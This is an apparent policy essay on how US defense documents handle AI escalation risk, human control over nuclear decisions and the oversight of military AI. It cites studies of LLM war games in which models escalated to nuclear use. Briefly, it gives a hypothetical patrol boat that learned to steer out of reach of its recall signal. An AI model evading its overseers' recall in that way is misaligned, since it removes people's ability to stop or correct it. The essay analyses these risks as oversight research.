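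Payne accepts part of this, writing that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions and that simulations are useful only if researchers work out where the models do and do not reason like people. But he also expects AI to play a growing part in assessing escalation and selecting targets, which would make the models' tendencies important. League and Dawson (2026) make the same point more strongly in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They expect future decision-makers to be teams of people and AI, so a study of human judgment alone would leave out part of the team. This is a convincing reason to study AI advisers, but not to treat the nuclear rates in these games as forecasts of what a president would do.

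A more serious problem is that the games themselves may cause the escalation. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore, simulated their own crisis between two nuclear-armed states. When the models set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson could not say which difference mattered.

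The rules of Payne's game support their suspicion. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won. A model that made concessions would usually lose territory, so it is less surprising that no model made any.

Payne did anticipate a related complaint, that the Cold War setting had primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He replied that some historical context is desirable, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently given identical instructions. Those differences show that the choice of model matters, but they don't rule out that the rules pushed all three models in the same direction.

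Other games have produced calmer results. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models chose much as people did in the early rounds but diverged later, and their explanations stressed stability and cooperation. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) doubts that even a close match would be enough, because people are too odd for a model of their typical behavior to capture. No one can check these simulations against a real nuclear war between states, because there has never been one.

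League and Dawson propose an inexpensive way to settle part of the argument. They would run one scenario a few hundred times with one model, changing only the goals and the way players choose their moves. If the escalation disappeared when the goals changed, the earlier studies would mostly have measured the effects of the games' design rather than the models' own tendency to escalate.

The inconsistency matters whichever side is right, because a staff officer who asks a model once how to respond to a rival's mobilization gets a single confident answer and cannot know that a second attempt might have produced a very different one. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game using language models should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an "auditable safety case", a documented argument for its safety that outsiders can check. Directive 3000.09 does not require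 one for planning software.

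## The Responsible AI Pathway of 2022 and the adoption strategy of 2023

The Responsible AI Pathway applies to the Department's AI in general, including software that drafts war plans or advises a commander, which Directive 3000.09 covers only if it is part of a weapon. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the 47-page plan, which came out on June 22, 2022, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). It was supposed to apply the ethics principles to the design, development and use of every system. The word "escalatory" had been removed from the principles two years earlier, so the officials who turned them into tasks had no instruction to look for escalation.

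### Trust as a route to speed

The Pathway's stated goal is trust, which "enables us to move faster". According to GAO's summary, responsible AI builds trust and accuracy, which overcome the uncertainty and hesitancy that slow adoption. This reasoning makes sense for most military software. A mechanic who has twice replaced a healthy engine part on a program's advice will start ignoring the program, wasting the money spent on it.

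Hesitancy is sometimes a safeguard. An officer who doubts an unexpected warning of attack and checks it against a second source is doing the job of a person in the loop. Trust is useful only when it matches how reliable the system is in that situation. A department that values trust mainly because it speeds up adoption has some reason to prefer too much trust over too little.

### The tasks that bear on loss of control

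The Pathway contains 64 tasks, which the Department calls lines of effort. Four of them bear most directly on loss of control:

- monitoring systems after fielding;
- having operators report emergent behavior;
- setting up procedures to deactivate functions;
- studying whether warfighting systems need a further review.

The first three could work well together, for example on the patrol boat that learned to steer out of reach of its recall signal. Monitoring would show that the boat missed more recalls at sea than in trials. Its operator might notice that contact always failed behind the same headland, and report it. The developers could then turn off the learned route planning and give the boat a fixed route, so that it could keep patrolling in the meantime. The governable principle mentions only turning off a whole system, but turning off one function is often more practical. A ship's crew,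 for example, could disable a faulty target-recognition feature without losing the ship's defenses.

But this process takes days or weeks, and it starts only when someone notices a problem. A unit that depends on a tool may also be slow to report that the tool is behaving oddly, for fear of losing it.

The three tasks would do less about escalation. In the previous section's example, two navies' programs kept sending more boats to a disputed reef. Monitoring would have shown Blue's boats following their instructions exactly, so an operator would have had no malfunction to report.

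The study of a further review might have mattered most, since decision-support software has no equivalent of the senior review for autonomous weapons. But a study doesn't oblige anyone to create one. The Pathway's division of labor was another weakness. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) provides guidance, while the services and agencies carry out many of the tasks and must find the staff and resources themselves.

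The Pathway's approach to risk management includes "risks from inaction". This is fair, because sailors must go on hunting mines if a mine-hunting robot is kept out of service. But it is hard to apply evenly, because the supporters of any project can point to a danger in not having it, and nobody can prove them wrong until much later. Still, the Pathway treats inaction as one risk among others, so the department can conclude that a particular system should be delayed.

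The Pathway's international tasks concern allies and partners. Shared standards may usefully prevent an ally's system from misreading an American one, but the tasks don't address misreading by a rival, which is more dangerous.

### The adoption strategy of 2023

In November 2023 the Department replaced its 2018 AI Strategy and 2020 data strategy with a 26-page strategy, much of which is about the ownership, quality and sharing of data. Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, explained that it described how to strengthen the organization so that people could keep deploying new AI weapons or tools, rather than picking out a handful of them (Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023)).

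The goal of the 2023 adoption strategy is "decision advantage", which the Department of Defense divides into five outcomes, including "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Precision should reduce unintended engagements. Speed can be harmful in a crisis, because it leaves leaders less time to stop an exchange of fire. Resilience means that the chain keeps working when an enemy jams a link or destroys a sensor. The strategy does not discuss the risk that a chain the enemy can't easily interrupt may also be hard for its owners to interrupt, unless they design a way to do it.

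Hicks told reporters that the strategy would also help with Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to counter China, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). The strategy itself hardly discusses autonomy, and the word appears only once, in the title of a document cited in a footnote.

#### How it proposes to manage risk

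The Department of Defense wants to deploy software in "hours or days, not months or years". Teams are to try out minimum viable products, the simplest versions that do a useful job, in operational environments, both to improve the software and to "manage emergent risks". The strategy calls for managing risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment".

"These risks" most naturally means weaknesses that a hacker could exploit, because the preceding sentence is about technical vulnerabilities that come with wider use of AI. Frequent updates are a sensible response to such weaknesses. But the Department makes a broader claim in the section on risk management, where it expects that each release "will incrementally reduce risk" and does not limit this to any particular kind of risk.

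That section first covers the difficulty of planning resources for a technology that changes so quickly, then adversaries stealing and exploiting American technology, privacy and civil liberties, and bias in data. At the end, the Department renews its commitment to the Pathway's objectives and to AI that is "governable", which is the closest the section comes to addressing loss of control.

A search of the strategy's full text finds no "nuclear", "crisis", "accident", "miscalculation" or "loss of control", and no form of "escalate" or "catastrophe". "Unintended" appears twice, each time before "bias". "Safety" appears once, in a description of the 2018 strategy. Lethal error comes up in an appendix on data quality, which includes a question for data managers about whether flawed assumptions could have "potentially fatal outcomes".

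The 2023 strategy does not repeat the 2018 strategy's proposal for dialogue and shared research to reduce miscalculation, so even that weak commitment lapsed. The new strategy's section on partnerships covers allies, industry, universities and other parts of the government, and China appears only as a competitor.

### When deployment is a good teacher

The Department has a good case for learning by deployment. People misjudge crises without AI too, so delay is dangerous if it leaves commanders with slow or incomplete information. Hicks argued at the launch that faster and more accurate decisions could be "decisive in deterring a fight" (Department of Defense). Pentagon officials were still making a similar case in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that research head Emil Michael stressed that the Department had historically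 deployed too little AI.

Frequent releases also expose faults early, while few units use the software and its developers still remember what they changed, rather than all at once after ten years of work on one big release. A team that releases software every week can usually release a repair within a week. The Department of Defense still wants testers involved throughout, and it reserves wide adoption for capabilities that succeed in "rigorous testing."

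In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, a former Pentagon official calls the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". This is right for much military software. For example, the same corrections make a tool that sorts maintenance records both safer and more useful.

The method depends on having failures to learn from and surviving them. The following figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the number of failures to learn from varies.

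| What the software does | How often people use it | Chance of a serious error per use | Errors to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts engine faults | 50,000 times a year | 1 in 50 | 1,000 a year |
| Suggests targets in exercises | 2,000 times a year | 1 in 100 | 20 a year |
| Advises a commander in a crisis | Once every two years | 1 in 10 | 1 every 20 years |

The crisis adviser is five times as likely as the engine software to fail on any given use, but its developers would wait twenty years on average for an error to study. The chance that it gets through its first five crises without an error is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If it does, it will have a clean ten-year record, and officers will have good reason, as far as they can tell, to trust it.

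Frequent updates make this worse. If the developers changed the adviser every month, it would go through 24 versions in the two years between crises, so success in the last crisis would be weak evidence about the current version. Everyday use wouldn't provide strong evidence either, because rivals behave differently when their forces are on alert.

Developers may learn very little even from an error that does occur. If the adviser wrongly reports that a rival is about to attack, and the commander puts his forces on alert, the rival may do the same, which makes the report look correct. Developers who later examine the records will see what the American system recommended but not what the rival intended.

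Finally, errors in the engine software do little harm, but if a false warning starts a war, the Department can't undo it with the next release. The claim that each release reduces risk is plausible when errors are frequent and their results can be repaired, but when errors are rare and their results irreversible, a release may just as easily add a new fault that nobody will notice for years.

The Department can limit the damage from errors it can't predict, as the Defense Innovation Board's circuit breakers would have done. It can run a new AI adviser alongside human staff for a year without letting anyone act on its output. It can also collect reports of near misses, which are much more common than disasters. The Pathway's reports of emergent behavior would be a natural source. The strategy calls for continuous experiments and exercises, and exercises can simulate crises, but an officer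 playing the rival may not react as the real rival would.

### Why the strategy left escalation out

The Department had already assigned related subjects to other offices. Its policy office was responsible for the directive on autonomous weapons, and the Department had promised human control over nuclear use a year earlier in a separate review of nuclear policy. At the launch, Hicks spoke of "creating policies appropriate for their specific use", and the Department's account of the event listed the weapons directive and a US political declaration on military AI as separate texts. An official working on data standards could reasonably have thought that preventing accidental war was another office's responsibility.

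This is the most convincing explanation, but it holds only if some office is responsible for each danger. Decision-support software largely has no such office, yet it is the kind of tool the strategy tries to spread. The strategy also never mentions Directive 3000.09, which contains the rules for weapons, though it could have cited the directive in a footnote, as it does the Pathway.

Classification explains less here than it did for the 2018 summary, because the strategy does not describe itself as a summary of a secret text and mentions no classified annex. The CDAO planned further guidance to accompany it, which officials described to DefenseScoop as "iterative" because the services had different needs. That guidance or other plans may discuss escalation, but a program manager who read only the strategy would not have known to look for it.

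Much of the 2023 adoption strategy is about hiring, contracts and data, where a discussion of nuclear war would be out of place. But the Department also used it to promise faster kill chains and stronger deterrence, and gave it a section on risk. The 2018 strategy was just as much a plan for adoption and still had a chapter on safety. The 2023 strategy probably lists the risks that its drafters dealt with in their own work. This is an ordinary failing and doesn't suggest that they decided to hide anything, but it left the strategy with no warning that faster decisions could widen a war.

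Hicks offered a different reason for confidence, that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" (Department of Defense). If so, a strategy for effective AI would also address safety, without a separate chapter on it. Her reasoning applies to errors in a system, but not to escalation that happens while every system works as designed.

### The memorandum of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It aims to make the military an "AI-first" force through seven projects with monthly progress reports. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, is meant to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Hegseth does not explain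 this phrase. A rival could easily misread pressure that changes quickly, so this is where one would most expect the memorandum to mention escalation.

The public text does not discuss military escalation. It uses "escalate" twice, both times to mean passing a dispute up the chain of command. A separate classified annex covers further initiatives and may discuss military escalation.

Hegseth writes in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and a badly aligned system's own behavior could lead to loss of control. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he uses "aligned" and "aligns" to describe keeping policies consistent with each other, so he might have meant that offices should not wait until they all agree.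 The technical meaning seems more likely, because few people would describe disagreement between offices as a risk to accept. If that is what he meant, the Department used the researchers' term for the problem and judged it a smaller risk than delay.

The ranking may be correct for many systems. An office assistant that sometimes misunderstands its instructions can still save a great deal of time. But Hegseth makes no exception for software that plans campaigns or helps select targets. The Pathway left officials to weigh the risks of inaction, whereas the memorandum settles the balance in advance for every use. The memorandum is also hard to reconcile with the argument that speed and responsibility go together, since it accepts some loss of alignment in exchange for speed.

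Several instructions put the ranking into practice. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A month is a short time to test a model for rare errors. In Payne's war games, one model looked fairly restrained until Payne added deadlines, which a hurried tester could easily leave out. The memorandum also requires officials to remove "blockers" in test and evaluation, among other areas, and to approach risk "as if we were at war". Risks that make sense in wartime may not make sense in a crisis, when the aim is usually to prevent a war.

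A monthly Barrier Removal Board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering can "waive non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board's power, read literally, could cover the directive's testing rules, which the directive's own waiver leaves in place. A Pentagon lawyer might answer that a general power does not override a specific procedure. The Senate's draft defense bill would partly settle the matter, because the board could not waive a review required by law.

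The same Under Secretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. GAO notes that since August 2025 he has also supervised the CDAO, which previously reported to the Deputy Secretary. One official therefore oversees both the office in charge of responsible AI and the board that can remove requirements from AI projects.

### What remains of the Pathway

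Hegseth's memorandum does not mention or withdraw the Pathway or the ethics principles. It keeps the method of the 2023 strategy, in which operators try out new tools in the field and send feedback "within days not years". The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both the memorandum and the 2023 strategy as its authority, so the Air Force still treated the 2023 strategy as current after the memorandum came out.

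The memorandum changes what "Responsible AI" means. A section meant to clarify the term requires models without ideological "tuning" and without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Neither requirement concerns monitoring a system or turning it off. Defense One wrote that the strategy casts suspicion on the whole idea of AI responsibility. Hegseth was milder in a speech that month, saying he wanted the Pentagon's AI to be responsible but had no use for models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). The CDAO must also bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, which could mean rewriting the Pathway's tasks without formally canceling them.

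The Pathway remains in force for weapons through the 2023 directive, at least until a new version of the directive changes that. For everything else, it depends on offices completing their assigned tasks. GAO found that 29 of the 64 tasks remained incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The total does not show how important the unfinished tasks are, and a missing training course would matter much less than a missing shutdown procedure.

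In February 2026, when the Department reported 378 uses of AI to GAO, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten positions. The working council that coordinates the responsible AI effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings (Oliverio). The gap began more than a year before Hegseth's memorandum, so the memorandum can't have caused it. GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the staff shortage.

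The CDAO's web page *Responsible AI* said in 2025 that the office did not develop or deploy AI unless it was aligned with the ethics principles. Across the Department, however, officials said AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its guidelines, according to the same GAO study, as reported in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

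In November 2026 the Department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI. The office's redesigned website now lists only its head and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, the Department's main AI system for command and targeting information (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganizing was normal but that who leads a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail". An operator who sees the software behave strangely may still know whom to call, but members of Congress and outside researchers can no longer look up who would be responsible for fixing it.

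## The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review: what the human-in-the-loop pledge covers

Neither public AI strategy contains the word "nuclear". Of the seven documents, only the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promises to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, and it does so in one sentence. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended a similar statement in 2021, two years after an argument over whether the United States should fully automate its nuclear response.

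### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that new weapons were leaving the President too little time to respond to a nuclear attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut this to about 30 minutes from land and 15 from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin feared that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could cut it to as little as six minutes.

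Under their proposal, the President would choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fit it, and direct the forces to carry it out. They wrote that this would go well beyond Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", because the American system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

Lowther and McGiffin were more cautious than their title suggests. They also considered building forces that could better survive a first strike, striking first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and placing missiles close to rivals so that the rivals would have as little time to respond as the United States. They admitted that an AI can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program can learn the board game Go, and that it might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". Their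 main complaint was that existing plans ignored that pressure.

Jack Shanahan, then the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had read the article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he told a conference that September, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Shanahan said he supported military AI as strongly as anyone, but he made an exception for nuclear command, partly because the technology was immature. His center was not helping to modernize the nuclear command system. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) also replied that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

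Much of this disagreement is about whether the United States has to respond before the warheads land. If its weapons and leaders can survive an attack, the President can wait for proof, and there is little reason to automate anything. The Department of Defense takes roughly this position in the 2022 review, stating that US forces can withstand a first attack and do not rely on launching while one is under way. Lowther and McGiffin doubted that the command system would survive as well as the weapons would. If they are right, the most direct remedy is a tougher command system, with or without AI.

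Officials who opposed letting a machine launch nuclear weapons still planned software to advise the people responsible for that decision. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) listed "Advance Decision Support Technology" among its plans for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This meant adapting new technologies for "information display and data analysis" to support the President and senior leaders. The passage does not mention AI, but machine learning is an obvious tool for analyzing data.

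### Where the pledge appears

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review makes the pledge at the end of a paragraph on "unintended nuclear escalation", which it attributes to the accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It first lists existing protections, including layers of control over land-based missiles, which it says are not on "hair trigger" alert. It then pledges that the United States "will maintain a human 'in the loop'" in all cases. This covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", specifically decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

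The pledge's placement makes it look like one more safeguard against accidents. False alarms are a different risk because they could lead the President to give a valid order for a bad reason, whereas an accidental or unauthorized launch happens without the President's order. The paragraph's opening sentence doesn't mention false alarms, but a later one refers to safeguards against "misinformed" launches, so the drafters probably had false alarms in mind.

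Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that the Pentagon's standard term for human involvement with AI and weapons had become "human on the loop", partly because some operations, such as those in cyberspace, move too fast to wait for a person. For nuclear weapons, the review returns to the stricter phrase "in the loop", which it puts in quotation marks but does not define.

#### No mention of AI

A search of the review's running text finds no "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "algorithm", and no form of "automate" or "autonomous". "Emerging technologies" appears twice, once as a possible subject for talks with China and once in a passage on developing nuclear systems. The pledge therefore applies to any machine, even a simple dead man's switch without AI, so nobody can escape it by arguing that a program does not count as AI. But this wording also gives the people who build nuclear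 systems no reason to look for problems peculiar to AI, such as software that works well on familiar data but fails on unfamiliar data.

Nine pages after the pledge, the Department of Defense includes "advanced decision support technology" in its plans for the next NC3 system. These plans closely follow the initiatives of 2018, so the phrase presumably still means better displays and data analysis. The Department does not connect this technology to the pledge or say how much of the President's briefing a machine may prepare.

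The review deals with escalation more fully than the AI strategies do. It warns that advances in cyber, space, air and undersea capabilities will probably create "complex and unpredictable pathways for conflict escalation". It promises guidelines for managing this risk, which will favor command networks that have passed stress tests and operating concepts that give leaders ways to limit a conflict. It also recommends war games and "red teaming", in which staff play the adversary, to make the United States less likely to misread a rival. AI could speed up events in all four domains, but the review does not make this connection. It also does not discuss a system's own behavior as a cause of loss of control. It plans to protect NC3 mainly against outside threats, such as cyberattacks.

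Early commentary on the review was mostly about subjects other than the human-in-the-loop pledge. Kimball (2022), in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, objected that the review combined nuclear and conventional forces so closely that a rival might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. (The rival's warning software could make the same mistake.) Kakuk, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, welcomed the renewed interest in diplomacy and a promised safety review. Neither mentioned the pledge, nor did the Congressional Research Service's summary for Congress that December.

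### What the words cover

The pledge applies "in all cases", including after an attack has destroyed most of the command system, which is when a dead hand would operate. It therefore rules out the system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The pledge covers detecting the attack, choosing the response and sending the order, as well as the President's decision, and their system would do those three things with no human in the loop. That would violate the pledge even if, as they could argue, the President had made the decision in advance.

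"Critical" is the weakest word in the pledge. The nuclear enterprise uses computers throughout, and not every step can require a person. The article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the harmless example of a word processor that completes the typist's phrases in a report. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing warning systems use "semi-automated technologies" to detect and track possible launches. "Critical" has to exclude some of these uses, but the review doesn't list the critical actions or assign anyone to list them. A contractor who automates the job of twenty analysts, one task at a time, could argue at each stage that the latest task was not critical.

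The word "informing" extends the pledge furthest, because without it the pledge would cover only what happens after the President decides. Few things, if any, are more critical to informing a launch decision than a report of an incoming attack, so the most natural reading includes early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, however, describes it as unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data.

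"Executing" covers the steps between the President's decision and the launch. This is the least controversial part of the pledge because human crews already carry out those steps.

"Initiate and terminate" covers starting and stopping nuclear use. Including termination is sensible, because an automatic system that kept firing after the President had agreed to a ceasefire could be as dangerous as one that fired first. But leaders make many decisions in a crisis that neither start nor stop nuclear use, such as dispersing bombers, sending submarines to sea or raising the alert level. Any of these could convince a rival that an attack was coming.

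The pledge also doesn't cover conventional attacks, even those that threaten a rival's nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI authorized to carry out non-nuclear attacks on satellites. If the rival also used those satellites to support its nuclear weapons, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was next, even though no American nuclear system had been involved.

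The pledge refers only to "a" human, so it also does not specify who that person must be or what they must know or be able to do. A general with an independent source of information would satisfy it, but apparently a junior officer with one screen and a confirm button would too.

### A false alarm in the five functions

In November 1979, an operational US nuclear command computer gave a false alarm of an attack because somebody had mistakenly loaded a training tape into it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses this case to show a weakness of automated warning. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so someone had to look beyond the data to recognize the mistake. An AI that combined all the data would almost certainly have judged the attack to be real.

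The Department of Defense lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control. The last two columns of this table are an interpretation, because the review does not discuss AI or apply the pledge to each function.

| Function in the 2022 review | What AI could do | Do the pledge's words reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, warning and attack characterization | Combine satellite and radar data; judge whether an attack is under way | Probably, through "informing" |
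| Adaptive nuclear planning | Work out flight paths; revise strike options during a crisis | Probably, if the results go to the President |
| Decision-making conferencing | Summarize the evidence and rank the options | Yes, but the people in the conference already satisfy it |
| Receiving and executing presidential orders | Route messages and check that they are genuine | Yes, through "executing" |
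| Enabling the management and direction of forces | Predict which parts will fail; recommend where to send bombers | Only for starting or stopping nuclear use |

Suppose the 1979 mistake happened in a system with AI at every stage. The warning software reads the tape and reports, with 97 percent confidence, that missiles are heading for the United States. A duty officer reviews this finding before it goes further, as the pledge probably requires. If the officer sees only the software's summary, or the same false data, the review adds nothing. Telephoning a radar station to ask what its own equipment shows would be a much better check, but the pledge does not require it.

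The planning software then produces options. US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces, prepares strike options in advance with other parts of the Pentagon, as John R. Harvey explains in a paper for the Nautilus Institute. The review states that the Secretary of Defense approves all these plans, so people check them whatever the pledge means. Changes made during a crisis are harder to check. The 2018 list of functions had only "nuclear planning", and the added word "adaptive" suggests plans that change with events. In the false alarm, the software might recommend launching the missiles in silos before the incoming warheads destroy them. An adviser with five minutes to study this option could confirm that it was feasible but not examine all the assumptions behind it.

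Next, the President confers with senior advisers. Everyone making the decision is human, so this stage satisfies the pledge no matter what is on their screens. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus" of options that leave out more creative solutions. For example, a program that ranks military responses might never suggest waiting ten minutes and calling the other government, even though that might be the best option.

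If the President orders a launch, an encoded message goes to the crews. A person at this stage is a good safeguard against a forged order or a rogue officer. But the crew checks that the order is genuine, not that the warning behind it was true, so a crew that followed its procedures perfectly would carry out a valid order based on the training tape.

The fifth function is mostly routine. US doctrine counts training, maintenance and logistics as part of managing nuclear forces, according to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A program that predicts when a missile part will fail poses little danger. A program that responds to the false alarm by moving bombers to other airfields could do more harm, because the rival would see real aircraft moving. The President might recognize the tape as a mistake a few minutes later, by which time the rival could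 have put its own forces on alert. Moving the bombers does not initiate nuclear use, so the pledge would not require a person to approve it. (Other rules almost certainly would.)

### Present but not in control

The main objection to the pledge is that a person can be in the loop without having real control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a command chain with no people in it until the last step, when a machine gives the national leader a confident recommendation. The article argues that this chain would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, even though the leader would have only the information the machine supplied.

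This is slightly unfair to the American wording, which seems to require people at every critical step in informing the President. But the objection still applies if the designers add one officer who approves the machine's finding and passes it on. Kimball similarly calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient", partly because governments have no agreed way of holding each other to it.

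*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", which at least make people discuss what the human is supposed to do. But Directive 3000.09 uses the second phrase and has never defined "appropriate", so changing the wording would not be enough.

#### Automation bias

The officer who approves the machine's finding may also trust it too readily. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drew up the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made this argument in a public debate in January 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), he said that excessive trust in automation had contributed to fatal accidents in war, in commercial aviation and on the roads. Self-driving cars drove very well in some settings, he said, but had suddenly hit fire trucks, parked cars and concrete barriers. He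 worried most that operators would stop checking a warning system with an excellent peacetime record, and that the system would then face something new in a crisis.

This evidence comes from other fields, and nuclear warning differs from driving in ways that could weaken or strengthen automation bias. A driver who has had no trouble for months may stop paying attention, whereas a warning officer knows that false alarms happen and that a mistake could kill millions. But Shanahan argues that time pressure, ambiguous information and extreme stress make automation bias worse, and a nuclear crisis would combine all three. It seems safe to assume that the bias would affect some officers, but nobody can measure how strongly it would affect them when missiles appeared to be on the way.

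#### When two sources become one

A traditional defense against false alarms is to compare readings from different kinds of sensor. The review relies on this defense when it cites "redundant sensors" as a reason for confidence. AI could weaken the defense even if all the sensors remain in place.

Suppose, using invented figures, that satellites and radars each wrongly indicate an attack in one hour out of every 10,000. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million hours, or about once in 11,400 years. Now suppose that a single program interprets both sets of data and a fault in it causes the errors. Both could then be wrong together as often as once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months, and the officer would still see two confirmations on the screen.

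Real systems would fall somewhere between these extremes. Designers need to give the person in the loop at least one source of information that has not gone through the same software.

#### AI outside the command system

In a crisis, a President relies partly on ordinary intelligence reports, and AI used to produce them could indirectly influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan, who had ruled out AI in nuclear command in 2019, was at least as concerned about this indirect influence by 2025. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many other military networks feed into them or could do so. Shanahan warned that tools such as Project Maven's image recognition and large language models could affect nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing.

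The false alarm would be more convincing, for example, if an intelligence summary the week before had predicted a surprise attack. If a language model had drafted that summary and overstated the evidence, the duty officer would have no way to tell. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in operations in Iran, so it is plausible that a language model would draft such a summary.

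The word "informing" in the pledge could cover such a summary, but only if whoever wrote the summary recognized it as critical at the time. Shanahan recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, which the posture review does not require. Disclosure would not correct an error, but the President's advisers would know which claims to check.

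### Better warning and more time

People also misread warnings and work slowly. In the January 2025 debate, Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, argued that AI should help analyze a possible attack. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, and each minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves the President one minute less to decide. If software can identify missiles and calculate their paths faster, Mineiro said, "you should absolutely do that" (Breaking Defense). Neither she nor Scharre wanted AI to make the launch decision.

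Several writers who worry about nuclear AI accept part of this case. A month before the posture review, Rautenbach (2022) wrote in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but that its limitations might also raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, thinks better detection could prevent close calls like those of the Cold War, but warns that AI might fail in a real crisis because it has no real data on nuclear conflict. Shanahan agrees that AI could improve early warning, but expects the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement to outweigh the benefits.

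In his answer to Mineiro, Scharre also said that there are no modern examples to train on, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He added that AI "can't" respond flexibly to new conditions. That claim was too sweeping, and it is less accurate now that models handle many unfamiliar problems well. The lack of data remains a strong objection to trusting the system. Developers can train and test warning software on simulated attacks, but the simulations contain guesses about how an enemy would behave, so a good score would show that the software's results match those guesses.

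Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on how the saved minutes are used. Suppose officers now need six minutes to assess a warning and software cuts this to two. The President could gain four minutes to think. But an officer might have used those four minutes to call the radar station and discover that the warning came from a training tape. The military might also come to expect a decision four minutes earlier, which would leave the President no extra time.

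The benefits are easier to secure if the software is used to look for reasons to doubt a warning. A program that compared incoming data with stored exercises might have recognized the 1979 tape within seconds. It could also flag that a supposed missile had launched from a civilian space center, or that one type of sensor had detected nothing. Officers would use its findings as grounds for checking, but would never take a lack of findings as proof of an attack.

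Such a program could also make the opposite mistake and cast doubt on a real attack. That would be serious, but the review claims that US forces could survive a first strike and still respond. If this is true, a delay does less harm than a launch in response to a false alarm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation instead describes American policy as launching on warning, with potentially less than 20 minutes to decide. A program that raised doubts would be much less useful to a President who felt bound to launch that quickly.

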